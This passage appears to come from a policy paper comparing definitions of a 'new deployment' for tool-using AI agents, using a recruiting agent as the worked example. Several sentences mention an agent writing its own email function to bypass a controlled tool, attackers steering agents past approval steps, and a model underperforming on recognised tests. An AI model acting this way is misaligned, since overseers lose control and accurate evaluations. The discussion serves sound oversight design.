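Under an *action* definition, a new deployment occurs each time the agent changes, sends, spends or starts something outside its own notes. Agents mostly harm people through such actions, and none could take effect without triggering the rule. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the tool call as the basic unit of agent security and argues that software should authorise each call when it happens instead of relying on broad permission at the start. Software can check permission almost instantly, but a safety assessment could take days, and an agent that needed one for each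 action would be too slow to be useful.

Having a person approve each important action, which a supporter might suggest instead, has its own weaknesses. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Kaptein and colleagues write that an attacker could lead an agent to the approval step through a series of harmless-looking actions, so the reviewer might see nothing wrong. Approving actions one at a time also does little to limit their combined effects, which Surapani and colleagues list among the main unsolved problems.

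A *version* definition counts a new deployment each time the agent starts using a new version of its own software or of a model. Developers number their releases, so this is easy to check, and the developer is usually the one responsible. California's SB 53 uses this kind of trigger, requiring a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model. An earlier California law requires developers to publish information about their training data each time they make a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to the public.

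However, developers choose the version numbers, and an agent that installs a tool or saves a biased note doesn't get a new one. Lawmakers could define versions more broadly. The glossary of the EU's Code of Practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, treats the same model with different tools or safety measures as different versions. That covers more of the changes that matter, but it is in effect a definition based on configuration.

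Under a *configuration* definition, a new deployment occurs whenever the agent's tools, models, data sources or standing instructions differ from those the provider assessed. Test results describe one configuration, so they may not apply after a change. *Anumati* (2026), a proposed consent protocol for agents, similarly calls for renewed checks when a hash of the agent's capabilities changes, because an agent can keep its identity while its model or tools change. Each service can require these checks after any change, as a financial service might, or only after a new version.

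A hash changes when someone corrects a spelling mistake in the instructions, just as it does when someone replaces the ranking model. Providers could deal with this by deciding in advance which parts affect the assessed results. CERRE's list of relevant changes includes input and output filters and safety thresholds, which matter a great deal even though they add no new ability. It may still be unclear who has to act, because the vendor, the customer or the agent itself can change the configuration.

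### Capability, authority, purpose and time

Under a *capability* definition, a new deployment occurs each time the agent's score on fixed tests rises by more than a set margin. This excludes releases that don't change the agent's capabilities and can include gains from better scaffolding. Similarly, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) can require a developer to review its safety framework after a material change in a model's capabilities.

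Only testing reveals a gain in capability. METR reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A model might also recognise a test and underperform, which the Code's glossary treats as a form of deception. In recruitment, counting only gains misses the main danger, which is that a ranking gets worse and harms applicants. A regulator could fix this by counting any large change in the score, up or down.

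Under an *authority* definition, a new deployment occurs when the agent can do something without fresh approval that it could not do when the provider assessed it. The closest existing proposal is *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026), which counts spending limits, autonomy, delegation and approvals as parts of an agent's authority, along with its permissions. One state is no more permissive than another if none of these parts is more permissive.

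The same idea gives a test for new deployments. If A₀ is the set of actions the agent could take when the provider assessed it, and A₁ is the set it can take now, a new deployment has occurred if

A₁ ⊄ A₀,

that is, if A₁ contains any action that A₀ does not. Suppose the logistics firm halves the recruiting agent's budget but lets it send CVs to a second vendor. Shajari would call the old and new states incomparable, since neither is more permissive in every respect. The test still counts the change, because sending CVs to the second vendor is new.

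Shajari also distinguishes changes that could affect an agent's authority from those that do. A new document reader might need extra permissions, but if it works with the existing ones, the agent's authority stays the same and no reassessment is due.

Regulators would have to look at the permissions that the software enforces, which may differ from the settings on the screen. In a test in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), the researchers set Claude to require approval before creating an email draft, but according to the log, no approval was needed. Kaptein and colleagues add that an agent could write its own function for sending email to bypass the controlled email tool. Regulators would also have to count the authority of a group of agents together, because otherwise three subagents could each receive a copy of the same budget.

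A more basic objection to the authority definition is that an agent needs no more authority to produce an unfair ranking than a fair one, so the definition can miss a change that makes rankings unfair. It is much better at catching changes that let an agent delete files or leak addresses.

A *purpose* definition counts each use outside the purpose the provider assessed as a new deployment. EU law already relies on purpose in its test for substantial modification and in its rule on customers who turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one. Purpose matters because the same code can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. CERRE suggests that a move from one listed high-risk use to another can be assumed to be a substantial modification, but finds it less clear what should happen when a single use expands.

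Software can't observe a purpose directly. For example, a request to sort people by forklift experience doesn't reveal why someone wants them sorted. An alternative is to look at how the result is used. If the sorted list determines who gets an interview, the agent is recruiting. Nannini and colleagues similarly consider whose rights an agent's actions affect. Looking at effects doesn't help identify who is responsible if the agent moved into the new use without anyone deciding it should.

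A *period* definition requires a new assessment after a fixed time, such as twelve months, even if nothing seems to have changed. It can catch slow drift and changes in the agent's surroundings. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues that these soon make a single evaluation before release out of date. But the agent may do a lot of damage before the review. If harmful changes begin at random times and persist, each lasts six months on average before an annual review can find it. Quarterly reviews would cut this to about six weeks, at roughly four times the cost.

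The table compares the seven definitions on the five criteria:

| Definition | Observable | Tied to risk | Hard to split | Workable | Assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Version | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Configuration | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Capability | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Authority | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
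| Purpose | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Period | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Configuration changes are only partly observable because a remote tool can change while its version number stays the same. A capability rule is hard to evade by splitting up a change only if the provider compares each score with the original assessment, and a purpose rule only if regulators look at all the subagents together. Under an authority rule, responsibility can be assigned because someone either granted the new permission or built an agent that could obtain it.

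The last column is the easiest to improve, since a law can name the responsible person in advance. Under the chapter of the Code reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, developers should assign risk management to senior executives and have a different executive monitor that work. A small vendor could name one person who has to respond whenever a trigger occurs.

### What each definition counts in the hiring example

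The version and authority definitions give very different results in the hiring example, though they look about equally good in that table. Suppose the software company assessed its recruiting agent for warehouse jobs, with the listed tools and models, and nothing blocks the agent from taking the six steps.

| Definition | 1. Listed spreadsheet tool | 2. Unlisted licence reader | 3. Outside ranking model | 4. Three subagents | 5. Nightly program | 6. Fine-tuned model |
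|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Version | No | No | No | No | No | Once in use |
| Configuration | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the one on an unlisted model | Yes | Once in use |
| Capability | No | If the tests include scanned licences | If scores rise | If scores rise | No | If scores rise |
| Authority | No | If it can delete or send files | Yes, CVs go to a new company | Only if they gain permissions | Yes, it acts without a new request | No |
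| Purpose | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Period | No | At the next review | At the next review, if still in use | No, they have stopped | At the next review | At the next review |

The version definition misses almost everything because the agent changes what it can do without anyone releasing new software. Under the purpose definition, nothing counts as a new deployment, since the company assessed this agent for recruitment. If the company had sold a general office agent and excluded hiring, the ranking in step 3 would count as a new purpose.

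The authority definition covers the steps that send data to a new company or let a program act on its own. It does not cover step 6, because the fine-tuned model uses only the permissions the agent already had, even though that step may be the most harmful for applicants.

### How many reassessments each rule requires

The count for a single vacancy doesn't show how much work a rule creates over a year. Suppose the logistics firm's agent makes 2,000 tool calls a day on 250 days a year, and one call in 500 goes to an unlisted tool. A rule that counted each such call as a new deployment would require four reassessments a day, or 1,000 a year. Most would repeat earlier work, because the agent would keep calling the same tools.

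The number of new deployments falls sharply if the rule counts only new authority. Suppose the 1,000 calls go to 24 different tools, each starting with no more permissions than the agent already had, and three of those tools need new permissions, such as to delete files or send CVs to another company.

| What triggers a reassessment | Reassessments per year |
|---|---|
| Every consequential action, if 600 of the 2,000 daily calls are consequential | 150,000 |
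| Every call to an unlisted tool | 1,000 |
| The first call to each unlisted tool | 24 |
| New authority for an unlisted tool | 3 |

The last figure depends heavily on how the agent runs new tools. Surapani and colleagues cite research showing that Model Context Protocol servers often run with broad access to their host computer. If every new tool gave the agent access it had lacked, all 24 would bring new authority and the rule would save no work. Vendors would therefore have a good reason to give new tools as few permissions as possible.

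A vendor could not avoid the problem by testing every tool in advance. Another study that Surapani and colleagues cite found 177,436 tools in public repositories, created in about fifteen months.

### Combining triggers

No single definition is enough, but some make up for one another's weaknesses. A rule could require reassessment after any gain in authority or any new purpose, with a full review every twelve months. The authority trigger would apply to an agent that gained permission to delete files, and the purpose trigger would apply to one that switched from helping warehouse workers to helping accountants. The annual review could find gradual changes that neither trigger caught.

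The EU's Code already combines events with a fixed period. Developers who sign it review their safety framework when they have reason to think it has been materially undermined, or after twelve months, whichever comes first. According to the European Commission's text, they need not repeat risk assessments that are still appropriate. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* similarly recommends regular evaluations, with extra ones after changes to the model, a tool's interface or policy, and after significant changes in the environment.

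For recruitment, the combination of authority, purpose and an annual review has a serious gap. Suppose the vendor replaces the ranking model in January with one that marks down older applicants. The agent's authority and purpose stay the same, so the change goes unexamined until the annual review. If the new model wrongly rejects two applicants a week at each of the vendor's 500 customers, that will add up to about 48,000 people before a review in early December.

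A narrow configuration trigger would close most of this gap. It would apply whenever someone, or the agent itself, adds or replaces a model, tool or saved note that influences the assessed decision. Suppose six of the firm's 24 new tools feed into the rankings, and one of those six is also among the three that need new authority. The firm would then do eight reassessments a year instead of 24. If the same share applies to the 300 tools that all the vendor's customers use, the vendor would have to test about 100. Many of the tests could be short, such as running a document reader on sample licences.

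A provider can often tell from the agent's design whether a tool needs a new permission and whether its output reaches the ranking. This definition therefore often avoids the main difficulty with substantial modification, where a provider has to test a change to find out whether it needs testing. Whether a tool's output reaches the ranking is harder to tell for most current agents, because the results of every tool call go into the same text, and almost anything in that text can influence the model. The vendor could give the ranking to a subagent that sees only the applications and the output of tested document readers. A faulty calendar tool would then be much less likely to affect who gets an interview.

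Nannini and colleagues would instead use drift monitoring as a trigger. Drift beyond a set threshold would lead to a reassessment, and the provider would follow a written procedure to decide whether the change was legally a substantial modification.

Partial tests should not restart the twelve-month period. Otherwise a vendor that tested one document reader every eleven months could postpone the full review indefinitely.

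### Continuous duties instead of triggers

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that periodic reports can keep regulators informed about agents, and suggest that regulators have ongoing visibility into how agents behave. One could go further and drop triggers altogether. A provider would then have to be able to show at any time that its agent was safe for the work it was currently doing, and nobody would have to decide whether the agent on a given day was a new deployment.

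An advantage of this approach is that it covers assessments that become outdated without any change to the agent, which a rule based only on changes to the agent would not. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that its developer evaluated under certain market conditions. If the market becomes much more volatile, the evidence no longer applies, even though the model, tools and permissions are the same. Shajari's system responds by reducing the agent's authority, for example by requiring human approval for trades, and can restore it once there is new evidence. It also blocks orders that were authorised before the reduction but are still in a queue. Shajari tested the system only on simulated trading, but the same problem could arise for a recruiting agent if a country introduced a new design of forklift licence.

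But a duty that applies all the time is hard to enforce. If an agent's rankings deteriorate gradually between March and June, an inspector cannot easily say when the provider broke the law. Courts also need dates to decide which liability rules apply and when claims expire. Regulators may also lack the staff to use a constant stream of information. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had about 125 employees in late 2025 for all its work, while METR had 30 and focused almost entirely on the risks of agents built on frontier models.

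Supporters can reply that providers would do most of the monitoring and regulators would only audit it. That would reduce the regulators' workload, but the providers' staff would still need triggers, because they would have to know which results should make them repeat a test or stop the agent.

The Code's continuous duty works in much the same way. Between full assessments, developers who sign the Code run lighter tests at chosen trigger points. According to the European Commission's text, these points can depend on time, training compute, user access or the model's affordances (roughly, what it can do in its surroundings). Depending on the results, the developer may then do a full assessment.

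The vendor of a recruiting agent could do the same on a smaller scale, using its daily drift tests on invented applications as the lighter tests. These would catch a problem with the new forklift licence only if somebody had added the licence's new design to those applications.
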